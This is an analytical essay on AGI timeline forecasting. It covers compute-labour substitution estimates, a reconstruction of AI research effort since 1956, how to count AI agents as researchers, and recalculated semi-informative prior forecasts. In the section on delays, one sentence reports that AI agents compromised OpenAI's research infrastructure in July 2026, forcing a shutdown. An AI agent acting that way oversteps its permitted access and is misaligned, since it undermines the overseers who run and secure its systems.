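Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by comparing computing per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies had needed computing and employees in fixed proportions, wages would have taken up a growing share of their spending, but that share fell.

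Their second estimate replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. That number is

E = x × (research computing / training computing)

where x allows for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. Each processor-hour became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The same fall in labour's share of spending now implies that experiments and people are complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

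Neither estimate is reliable. If the first equation were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second has a worse problem with data, because Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% estimate for the same company and year implies that research computing was nine times training computing, though the two estimates may use different definitions of research.

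An error in this ratio would affect σ only if the ratio changed. The assumption also implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and it puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. The second estimate therefore reflects only how headcount moved with prices, given the size of training runs. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and there are only 27 observations. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

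The choice between the two versions affects how to count trials. If near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, and research and training computing grow at the same rate, a company that can run 30 such experiments this year can run 30 next year, however many researchers it hires. Trials would then accumulate in proportion to calendar time, even though effort was growing quickly. If researchers can substitute for computing as easily as the first estimate implies, researcher-years remain a reasonable measure of effort.

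### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt (2025) tries to show that labour matters by imagining a company with much less of it. Each of the three companies in the table uses, in total, as much computing as 10 million H100 processors running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
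| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading company | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | The level of the world's best 100 |
| Processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one year.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If losing that much labour makes research ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it about ten times faster. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is 20 times faster. Anyone who thinks computing power is the only real limit should expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp. To allow for duplicated work, he cut SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but raised AutomatedCorp's 50-fold. With a λ of 0.7 for the cut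 and 0.3 for the increase, the cut slows progress about threefold and the increase speeds it up by about the same factor.

However, cutting an input can hurt output more than increasing it helps. A wheat farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little from 100 times as much. Greenblatt answers that AI research doesn't depend on such a narrow balance of inputs, because the computing available to it grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without making either computing or researchers' labor useless.

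A commenter on the essay objects that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow over that period, because the largest models grew too. If researchers had kept their experiments at 2012 sizes, extra chips would probably have stopped helping. Researchers might also never have discovered how to train models to reason if they had experimented only on models as small as GPT-2, which may be too weak for such methods to have any visible effect.

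Greenblatt answers that an automated company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to its size. He estimates that this might mean training the final model with a thousandth of the computing, a loss equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. He also points out that some methods developed on small models, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, still work in much larger ones. Both replies are plausible, but only experiments at several scales could show how much researchers lose by working on smaller models.

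The thought experiment can't show whether research needs calendar time, because Greenblatt tells readers to ignore any limit on how quickly a computation can finish. To researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, a 54-day training run would feel like more than seven years.

### When a delayed step holds up the rest

A long training run slows research only if other work has to wait for it. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It did so to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour follows human intentions), according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining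 Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in their model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. They think this estimate is slightly too low.

The delay slows progress so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and a run that starts in January can use what they learned in December. A late step delays a project only by the time beyond its slack, which is how long the step can slip before other work has to wait. With 40 days of slack, for example, a step that runs 42 days late delays the project by two days.

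A shorter delay can slow progress much more when it holds back the systems that do the research and recurs with every new model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland projects that the wait would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

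OpenAI had two interruptions in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that training depended on. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra models, which might have had critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra fell by 59%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17%. This made up for about 85% of the loss, so total use fell by only about 2%.

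The first interruption removed something many projects needed, while the second left other work for the processors to do. Even if the processors stayed busy, progress may have slowed, since researchers' second-choice experiments may be worth less than their first.

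## Reconstructing the effort spent on AI since 1956

To count trials in researcher-years or doublings, a forecaster needs to know how many people worked on AI in each year since 1956, but nobody kept such a record. The surviving evidence is attendance at early meetings, some budgets and membership figures, and later counts of papers and authors, all covering different groups of people. A forecaster can still estimate the total by deciding who counts as working on AI, estimating the headcount for a few years that have usable evidence, assuming steady growth in between, and adding up the yearly headcounts.

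### The first four decades

McCarthy and colleagues asked for ten people for two months at Dartmouth. About 20 came for part of the summer, and only three stayed throughout. Davidson assumes ten researchers in 1956, which is probably about right for a full year's work. When McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at MIT in the late 1950s, the university gave them two programmers, a secretary and six graduate students. In the 1960s the US Defense Department paid for much larger laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and Edinburgh became the main British centre. There were plausibly 1,000 researchers worldwide by 1973, but that figure could be wrong by a factor of three.

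In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and the government stopped supporting AI at all but a few universities. The US Defense Department also cut its AI budgets in the mid-1970s. Funding grew again with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1979, had more than 10,000 members at the height of this boom, and over 5,000 people came to its largest conferences. Many of these people sold or managed software rather than doing research, but the figures also leave out most researchers in Europe and Japan. In 1987 the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, and government funding fell again.

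Nobody knows how many people left the field each time. Budgets can fall faster than headcount, because professors keep their jobs and some researchers continue their work under another name, such as pattern recognition or machine learning. Computer science as a whole kept growing. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) found that the number of people publishing in it each year began to grow faster in the late 1980s, just as AI lost its funding. The series below therefore hold the number of AI researchers constant from 1973 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

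### Growth rates from papers, authors and conferences

The growth rates that Davidson collected in 2021 range from 3% to 21% a year. The highest is for attendance at the largest conferences between 2011 and 2018. OECD data on AI publications gave 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but only 3% over the last ten of those years. He also calculated growth from headcounts, starting with ten people in 1956. The 22,400 researchers who he says published in 2019 imply growth of 13% a year, and Tencent's estimate of 200,000 implies 17%. He preferred 11.4%, the average growth in peer-reviewed papers over 20 years, from Stanford's 2019 AI Index.

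The 22,400 people published at leading conferences in 2018, not 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019), although growth since 1956 is 13% a year either way. The figure of 11.4% for annual growth in papers looks too high. *Introducing the AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) puts the increase in peer-reviewed papers between 1998 and 2018 at "more than 300%", which is a little over fourfold, or about 7% a year. At 11.4%, they would have increased almost ninefold. Averaging yearly growth rates may explain part of the gap, because it exaggerates growth when the rates vary. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 20% fall averages 15%, but the total grows by only 9.5% a year.

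Newer counts of papers mostly give similar rates. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI publications rise from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or 8.8% a year, with growth of 6.3% in the final year. A narrower count in Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* grew from just under 10,000 in 2000 to 60,000 in 2024, or about 8% a year. The broadest count, in China Daily (2025), grew from 308,900 journal papers in 2015 to 954,500 in 2024, or 13% a year.

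Some much higher growth figures reflect changes in database coverage more than growth in research. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts 194 authors in 2000 and nearly 54,000 in 2019, growth of 34% a year, but far more than 194 people were publishing on AI in 2000. AI papers on the preprint site arXiv increased 20-fold between 2010 and 2019, according to VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019), but much of that increase came from researchers starting to post their papers there.

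Conference attendance also grew very fast until 2019, but has grown more slowly since. The organizers of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, expected 13,500 people in 2019, more than nine times as many as in 2012, which implies growth of at least 37% a year. Attendance reached 26,380 in 2025, so it grew about 12% a year after 2019. The 16 conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had 101,120 attendees in 2025, but this total counts some people more than once and includes those who only watched online.

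Counting papers may understate growth in the number of researchers, because authors per paper rose much more than papers per author. In the *Star Scientists* data, the average paper had about two authors in 2000 and four in later years. Across science, the average author went from publishing about two papers a year to 2.5.

### A central series

These averages give a rough headcount. With four authors on each of 258,000 papers and 2.5 papers per author, about 413,000 people published on AI in 2024. Many were students, lecturers or specialists in other fields, so I assume that each spent half their time on AI research, which makes the equivalent of about 206,000 full-time researchers. The same calculation for 2000, with a sixth as many papers, two authors per paper and two papers per author, gives about 21,000. The number therefore grew by 10% a year, and at that rate it would reach 250,000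 in 2026.

The central series below joins these figures to the early guesses, using 10,000 researchers for 1987. It also assumes 1,000 researcher-years of relevant work before the field began.

| Period | Researchers at end of period | Researcher-years in period | Doublings of cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1973 | 1,000 | 3,700 | 2.2 |
| 1974–1980 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 1.3 |
| 1981–1987 | 10,000 | 27,000 | 1.7 |
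| 1988–1993 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1.3 |
| 1994–2000 | 21,000 | 104,000 | 1.0 |
| 2001–2016 | 96,000 | 792,000 | 2.3 |
| 2017–2026 | 250,000 | 1,612,000 | 1.4 |

The total since 1956 is 2.6 million researcher-years and 11.3 doublings. The last ten years account for 62% of the researcher-years but only 12% of the doublings, slightly less than their 14% share of the time since 1956.

Cumulative effort went through more doublings per year during the periods of funding cuts than in the last decade. By 1973 the field had grown so quickly that its 1,000 researchers, with no new hires, could match all previous effort in less than five years. Even if the cuts had halved the workforce for the next seven years, cumulative effort would have risen by 0.8 doublings.

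The table also shows a problem with assuming one growth rate throughout, as Davidson does for simplicity. Ten researchers growing by 11% a year from 1956 would have become about 6,500 by 2018, less than a third of the number who published at leading conferences that year. The field must have grown faster than 11% a year in its early decades.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

The choice of definition changes the headcount far more than any uncertainty about the 1970s. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States design, train or deploy AI systems. They trained a classifier to recognize such jobs from the duties listed in job advertisements, and assumed that AI jobs make up the same share of each occupation's current workers as of its advertisements. An earlier definition from the same research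 centre, based only on occupation, would give nearly 28 million.

At the other extreme, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, count 106,622 papers at 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024, less than half the number the AI Index counts for 2024 alone. An even narrower count would include only the conference authors whose research had a notable impact on the industry, about 4,000 of the 22,400 according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*.

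Counts that cover several years can also overstate how many researchers were active in any one year. Asia Business Daily describes an analysis of about 200,000 researchers who wrote some 96,000 papers between 2015 and 2024. Most scientists publish only occasionally, so the number active each year was far lower.

The low series counts only authors at leading conferences. It stands at 22,400 in 2018 and then grows by just under 11% a year, close to the rate from 2015 to 2018, to reach 50,000 in 2026. The high series counts everyone who builds AI systems. For 2017, it uses Tencent's figure of 200,000. For 2026, it starts from 519,000 in the United States, which has 42% of the AI authors and inventors that Stanford HAI lists in 21 countries, excluding China. That share implies about 1.2 million AI developers across the 21 countries, and a cautious guess for China brings the total to 1.5 million.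 Some of the apparent growth in the high series since 2017 may come from switching between two definitions.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2026 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 1.5 million |
| Cumulative researcher-years | 550,000 | 2.6 million | 7.6 million |
| Share of effort in 2017–2026 | 58% | 62% | 79% |
| Doublings, 100 researcher-years before 1956 | 12.4 | 14.7 | 16.2 |
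| Doublings, 1,000 before 1956 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 12.9 |
| Doublings, 10,000 before 1956 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Doublings in 2017–2026 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Cumulative effort in the high series is 14 times that in the low one, but the number of doublings differs by fewer than four. All three series treat researchers as equally productive, so if average quality has fallen, the recent figures are too high.

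### Work that was not aimed at AGI

Most AI researchers have worked on problems such as medical imaging, speech recognition and warehouse robots rather than trying to build AGI. Leaving them out would hardly affect the number of doublings if the share working toward AGI had stayed constant, but that share probably fell. The field's founders talked openly about machines with general intelligence, while many of their successors avoided the subject after the funding cuts.

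Generative AI, the research area closest to today's general-purpose systems, accounted for about 34,000 publications in 2024, or 13% of the total. If all work up to 1987 was aimed at AGI but only 13% of the work since then was, cumulative effort in the central series falls to about 380,000 researcher-years, and the number of doublings falls from 11.3 to 8.6.

Leaving out research with narrow aims is probably too strict, because such research has contributed a great deal to general systems. Computer vision researchers, for example, helped show that large neural networks trained on graphics processors worked better than the alternatives. To leave out such work, a forecaster has to know in advance which research matters for AGI, and Davidson's method excludes that knowledge.

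Counting only companies that say they are building AGI produces a series that grows much faster. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold yearly growth for leading companies, which would bring a company of that size to between 3,100 and 6,900 employees in two years. With sustained tripling, cumulative effort would double 1.6 times a year, compared with 0.14 in the central series. This count starts from almost nothing because it leaves out the decades of published research that the companies built on.

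### How much work came before 1956

Counting effort on a log scale requires an estimate of the work done before the official start, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier production by dividing the first year's production by its growth rate. Applied to AI, with ten researchers in the first year and 11% annual growth, this method gives about 90 researcher-years of earlier work.

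But the people at Dartmouth relied on much more than 90 researcher-years of work. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a mathematical model of neurons in 1943, Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and Alan Turing had described a general computing machine. A hundred people working on such subjects for ten years would have done the 1,000 researcher-years that the central series assumes. Including the logic, statistics and neuroscience behind those subjects could raise the figure to 100,000, the work of 2,000 people over 50 years. That would leave only 4.8 doublings since 1956.

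A forecaster who includes these neighbouring fields before 1956 should also include them afterwards, because AI researchers kept using their results. Statisticians and neuroscientists far outnumbered AI researchers for decades, so the combined series would at first grow more slowly than one for AI alone.

Davidson also considered starting the calendar count in 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work. Treating every year equally would add almost 7,000 failures. He instead weighted the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that together they equalled only 139 to 220 years at the average pace since 1956.

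Each tenfold increase in the starting stock removes about 3.3 doublings, nearly all of them from the field's early years. In the central series, raising the stock from 100 to 10,000 researcher-years leaves the number of doublings in 2017–2026 at 1.4. The starting stock therefore affects the count of past failures but barely changes the current rate of new trials.

### Whether AI agents count as researchers

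Until about 2024, a forecaster counting researchers could leave out AI systems. But by August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked.

One option is to treat agents as tools and count only people. Compilers, which translate code into a form machines can run, have saved programmers a lot of time since the 1950s, and nobody adds that time to the number of researchers. In the idea production function, better tools belong in A or δ rather than in L. Counting the time saved by agents but not by compilers would exaggerate recent growth in effort. Unlike a compiler, though, an agent can choose what to try next, write an experiment, run it and act on the result. If agents eventually do all the research, a count of people would show effort falling to zero while progress continued, so at some point the forecaster has to count agents too.

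Converting hour for hour is simple, but an agent's hour has no fixed value. Cunningham and colleagues model the effective number of AI researchers as

N = K × C^γ

where K is the computing power used to run agents, C is their capability, and γ measures how far better agents can replace more of them. If C is the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, earlier studies imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. Each extra point on the index then makes the same computing power worth 16% to 35% more researchers, and ten points make it worth 4.5 to 20 times as many. The range is wide partly because the estimate combines two studies that used different tasks and older models. It does show that nobody should add agent-hours from 2024 and 2026 at the same rate.

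Another approach is to estimate how much more people get done with agents. If a researcher with agents does the work of two without them, the agents add one researcher. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and that Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of about 4. These are people's own estimates, and speeding up someone's coding need not speed up their research as much. A related measure, lines of code merged per engineer per day, rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but agents may simply write longer programs.

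A more conservative conversion uses cost. If a researcher costs OpenAI $2,000 a day, a guess for illustration, the $600 or so of computing that its median researcher uses daily on agents would pay for 0.3 of another researcher. Companies would buy more agent time if an extra dollar spent on it produced more than a dollar spent on salaries, so their spending is some evidence of what they think agents are worth at the margin. But this conversion can greatly understate the total benefit when the first hours of agent work are much more valuable than the last.

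The spending-weighted measure of effort that Cunningham and colleagues use avoids converting agents into people at all. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on computing for experiments and 10% on running agents. In a year, staff doubles, experimental computing grows 3.3-fold and agent computing grows tenfold. Using logarithms,

0.3 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 3.3 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 1.15

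so effort grows by a factor of e^1.15, or about 3.2. The tenfold rise in agents contributes only a fifth of this growth, because they take up so little of the budget. The method measures growth from year to year, which is what the log-effort count needs. But counting experimental computing as effort makes the result hard to join to a historical series of people.

The table applies each conversion to the central series for 2026, as if all 250,000 researchers had used agents throughout the year as heavily as OpenAI's did in August.

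| How agents count | Researchers added per person | Doublings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As tools | 0 | 0.14 |
| By cost | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| By a twofold productivity gain | 1 | 0.26 |
| Hour for hour | 3.1 | 0.50 |

How agents are counted matters much more for the raw-effort count. If an hour of agent work counts as an hour of human work, 2026 alone would contain 29% of all the effort since 1956, compared with 9% if agents count as tools.

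Most of the field uses agents much less than OpenAI does. If only 10,000 people at leading companies had worked this way, even the hour-for-hour conversion would give just 0.16 doublings in 2026. Leaving agents out of a history that ends in 2026 is therefore a small error in the log-effort count. The starting stock and the definition of a researcher matter more.

That would soon change if agent work kept growing quickly. Suppose those 10,000 people's agents did 31,000 researcher-years of work in 2026, and that amount tripled every year while the human workforce grew by 10%. Agents would overtake people in 2029, and cumulative effort would rise by 0.4 doublings that year and one doubling in 2031.

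## The same seventy years counted in each unit

In 2021, Davidson forecast a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 on the calendar count and an 8% chance on the log-effort count. The same arithmetic gives forecasts from the end of 2026.

### How 4% becomes 8%

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails after n failures is (299 + n)/(300 + n). Multiplying these chances over the next m trials cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves

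chance of success within m trials = m/(299 + n + m)

If each calendar year counts as one trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, and there are 16 more trials by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those 16 trials is 16/379, or 4.2%.

The log-effort count uses the same formula, with ordinary years as trials. An ordinary year is a year of research in a field that grows at Davidson's expected 4.3%. A year of AI research at 11% growth counts as ln 1.11/ln 1.043, or 2.48, ordinary years. AI therefore had 159 failed trials by 2020 and would have another 40 by 2036, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

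The 4.3% is itself debatable, since a few large, slow fields in the US total could be hiding many small ones that grow at 8%, as Davidson notes. With 8.6% as the usual rate, near the top of the range for individual fields, the forecast falls to 5.1%. (The table in his appendix that gives this result has 4.3% in its heading, but its figures are the ones that follow from 8.6%.)

### Starting from the end of 2026

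By the end of 2026 the calendar count has 70 failures, and ten trials remain before the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those ten years is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. On the log-effort count, 70 years at 11% growth equal 174 ordinary years and the next ten equal 25, so the chance is 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5.0%.

Both forecasts have fallen by more than a third since 2021, mostly because the deadline is closer. Over 16 years from the end of 2026, the calendar count would still give 4.2% and the log-effort count 7.7%.

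The table shows how the log-effort forecast for 2036 depends on the growth rate of AI research, assuming that rate has been constant since 1956 and stays the same.

| Yearly growth of AI research | Davidson's forecast, from the end of 2020 | Same method, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| 21% | 11% | 6.8% |

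Making growth in research effort seven times as fast raises the forecast only about three and a half times, because faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials. The number of peer-reviewed papers grew by about 7% a year from 1998 to 2018, and at that rate the log-effort count gives a forecast only modestly above the calendar count's 2.6%. The central series of researcher-years reconstructed earlier, which grew quickly at first and by 10% a year recently, gives 4.6%.

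In the long run the two counts nearly agree. If the AI workforce grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4.3% after that, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 19% on the log-effort count and 17% on the calendar count.

### If effort doubles every year

Suppose the research workforce doubles every year from the end of 2026. After seventy years of 11% growth, cumulative effort equals 9.6 years of work by the present workforce (one divided by the continuous growth rate, 0.104). Ten years of smooth doubling add (2^10 − 1)/ln 2, or 1,476, years of work by the present workforce. Cumulative effort therefore rises 155-fold, or 7.3 doublings. An ordinary field takes 16.5 years per doubling, so these ten years count as 120 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 120/(299 + 174 + 120), or 20%.

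With λ = 0.5, the forecaster adds up the square root of the workforce instead. That total rises only 5.7-fold, an increase that would take an ordinary field 82 years, and the chance falls to 15%. Counting calendar years gives a 2.6% chance regardless of the size of the workforce.

Most of the effect comes in the second half of the decade. The first year of doubling raises cumulative effort by just 15%, equivalent to 3.3 ordinary years, because so much work has already been done. The first five years are equivalent to 41 ordinary years and the next five to 79. Ten doublings would also turn 250,000 researchers into 256 million, so nearly all the new workers would have to be AI agents. The 20% therefore depends on how much research an agent can do in an hour, which nobody knows well.

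| Count, and what happens from 2027 to 2036 | Ordinary years added | First-trial probability 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar count | 10 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Log-effort, workforce stops growing | 17 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Log-effort, 11% growth continues | 25 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Log-effort, workforce doubles yearly, λ = 0.5 | 82 | 6.6% | 15% | 23% |
| Log-effort, workforce doubles yearly, λ = 1 | 120 | 9.3% | 20% | 31% |

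Without a surge, the first-trial probability affects the forecast more than the choice of unit does. Moving from 1/1000 to 1/100, the ends of Davidson's range, changes the calendar forecast sixfold, while switching to log effort only doubles it. With a surge, the choice of unit matters at least as much as the first-trial probability.

### Testing the raw-effort count on past decades

The raw-effort count needs its own starting guess, G, the number of researcher-years that the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to exceed. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in any period is then

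new effort/(G + past effort + new effort)

A forecaster with only a vague idea of the difficulty might choose a small G and rely on the record to correct it. Once past effort is much larger than G, the guess hardly matters, and the chance for the next period is that period's share of all effort up to its end. At 11% growth, the share for a decade is 1 − 1/1.11^10, or 65%, and it would have been the same in every past decade.

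Growth was uneven, so the table uses the central effort series. For each period, the table shows the chance of AGI that a forecaster would have assigned if they knew how fast the field was about to grow and had not yet seen AGI.

| Period | Raw effort, G = 1,000 | Raw effort, G = 1 million | Log-effort count | Calendar count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | 60% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 1981–1987 | 70% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
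| 1988–1993 | 61% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 1994–2000 | 51% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 2001–2016 | 80% | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| 2017–2026 | 62% | 45% | 5% | 3% |
| No AGI in any period | 0.2% | 28% | 69% | 86% |

With the small guess, counting raw effort makes AGI more likely than not in each of six consecutive periods, but it arrived in none of them. If those odds were right, the chance of that was about 1 in 550. This record is a reason to doubt the 65% chance that the same reasoning gives for the coming decade.

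But the test rules out counting raw effort only when the guess for G is small. If G is a million researcher-years, the failures are unsurprising and the chance of AGI by 2036 is still 55%, falling to 4% if G is 100 million. We can't tell from the record which of these guesses is better, so the case against counting raw effort still depends on the evidence that research gets harder.

The test is also weak evidence about the other two counts. The calendar count does best in the last row only because it always gives low chances, and someone certain that AGI is impossible would score 100%. The 86% and 69% differ by a factor of 1.2, which is hardly a reason to prefer one count to the other.

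### Mixing the counts

A forecaster who is unsure which count is right can give each a weight and average the forecasts. Davidson argues that the weights must change as failures accumulate. He imagines a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, with each possibility equally likely. Someone who never changed those weights would give every press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. That contradicts their belief that there is a 50% chance the button never makes a sound.

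The correction is to multiply each weight by the probability of the record so far under that count, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The table shows this for three counts and the possibility that AGI can't be built.

| | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI from 1957 to 2026 | Weight at end of 2026 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar count | 30% | 81% | 46% | 2.6% |
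| Log-effort count | 30% | 62% | 35% | 4.6% |
| Raw effort, G = 1,000 | 30% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 63% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 19% | 0 |

With the starting weights, the average forecast for 2036 would be 21%, nearly all of it from raw effort. With the corrected weights, it is 2.8%. If the raw-effort forecaster had started with G at a million, that count would keep 14% of the weight and the average would be about 10%. A count that gives a high probability of AGI can supply most of the average even with a small weight, provided it did not make early AGI too probable.

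Reweighting matters much less between moderate counts. With equal starting weights on the calendar and log-effort counts, Davidson's 2021 forecast was 6.1% before reweighting and 5.9% after. His overall estimate of 8% puts 30% weight on each of these two counts, 30% on one based on computing power, and 10% on AGI being impossible. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

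Starting with too high a probability of AGI can lower the final forecast. In the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson (2021) considers a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of being impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule, with its 50% first-trial probability. By 2020 the failed trials count so heavily against Laplace's rule that the probability of impossibility is over 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead, the probability of impossibility rises only to 29% and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

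### Objections to the forecasts

A commenter on Epoch AI's explainer called the framework useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success could inform all the later ones. Davidson, who doesn't take the trials literally, answers that other reasonable ways of spreading the probability give similar results. For example, if failures never lowered the estimate, his calendar forecast from 2020 would have been 5.2% instead of 4.2%. He expects any alternative that keeps the same beliefs about difficulty to change the forecast by less than a factor of two.

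He allows one exception, a method that singles out the years before 2036 as unusually likely or unlikely to bring AGI. He considers such a method unreasonable for someone who knows nothing about AI systems. People who do know about them may have good reason to single out those years, so his factor of two doesn't limit how far an informed forecast can move.

The dependence on the first-trial probability, which Epoch AI also emphasizes, is harder to answer. Nuño Sempere, commenting on Davidson's summary, suspected him of counting the failures twice. We call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because nobody has built it in 65 years, so a forecaster who starts with low odds because of that label shouldn't lower them again for the same 65 years. Davidson replied that AGI could fairly have been called highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about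 the failures may have influenced his range of first-trial probabilities, in which case his forecasts are too low.

Sempere also defended Laplace's rule. If AGI does not arrive before 2028, the rule gives it about a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, which is within Davidson's range of 1% to 18%, and counting days instead of years hardly changes the answer. Davidson pointed out that the unit stops mattering only after enough time has passed that the rule would have made AGI's arrival by then very likely. The organizers of the Dartmouth workshop were very hopeful, which he accepts as a reason for somewhat higher starting odds, though not for 50%.

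One way to check those odds is to apply them to other technologies. Another reader suggested that the framework should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and a cure for ageing, and Davidson agreed. If ten such projects each had a 1 in 300 chance of success a year, one would succeed about every 30 years. If each had a 1 in 50 chance, one would succeed every five years, which is much faster than such technologies have arrived in the past.

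The counts also treat growth in the field only as a source of more trials, but people join a field partly because it is doing well, so growth may also be evidence of progress. Suppose a surge in hiring and investment is three times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is not. Seeing such a surge would then raise a 5% forecast of AGI within ten years to 14%. The boom in expert systems is a reason to keep that multiplier small. In the central series, the workforce grew tenfold between 1980 and 1987, during the boom, although AGI was not close.

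### Forecasts that use what AI systems can do

People who do look at AI capabilities gave far higher figures in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports a debate between Ege Erdil, a co-author of the estimates of λ for chess engines and other software, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

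Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026), although he had long argued that AI models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

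The table sets these beside the chance of AGI over the same periods on each count, with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Forecast | Forecaster's figure | Calendar count | Log-effort, 11% growth | Log-effort, workforce doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, within a year | 33% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Erdil, before 2029 | 20% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Kokotajlo, before 2029 | over 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
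| Patel, by the end of 2030 | expects it | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Erdil, by the end of 2040 | 50% | 3.7% | 6.8% | 28% |

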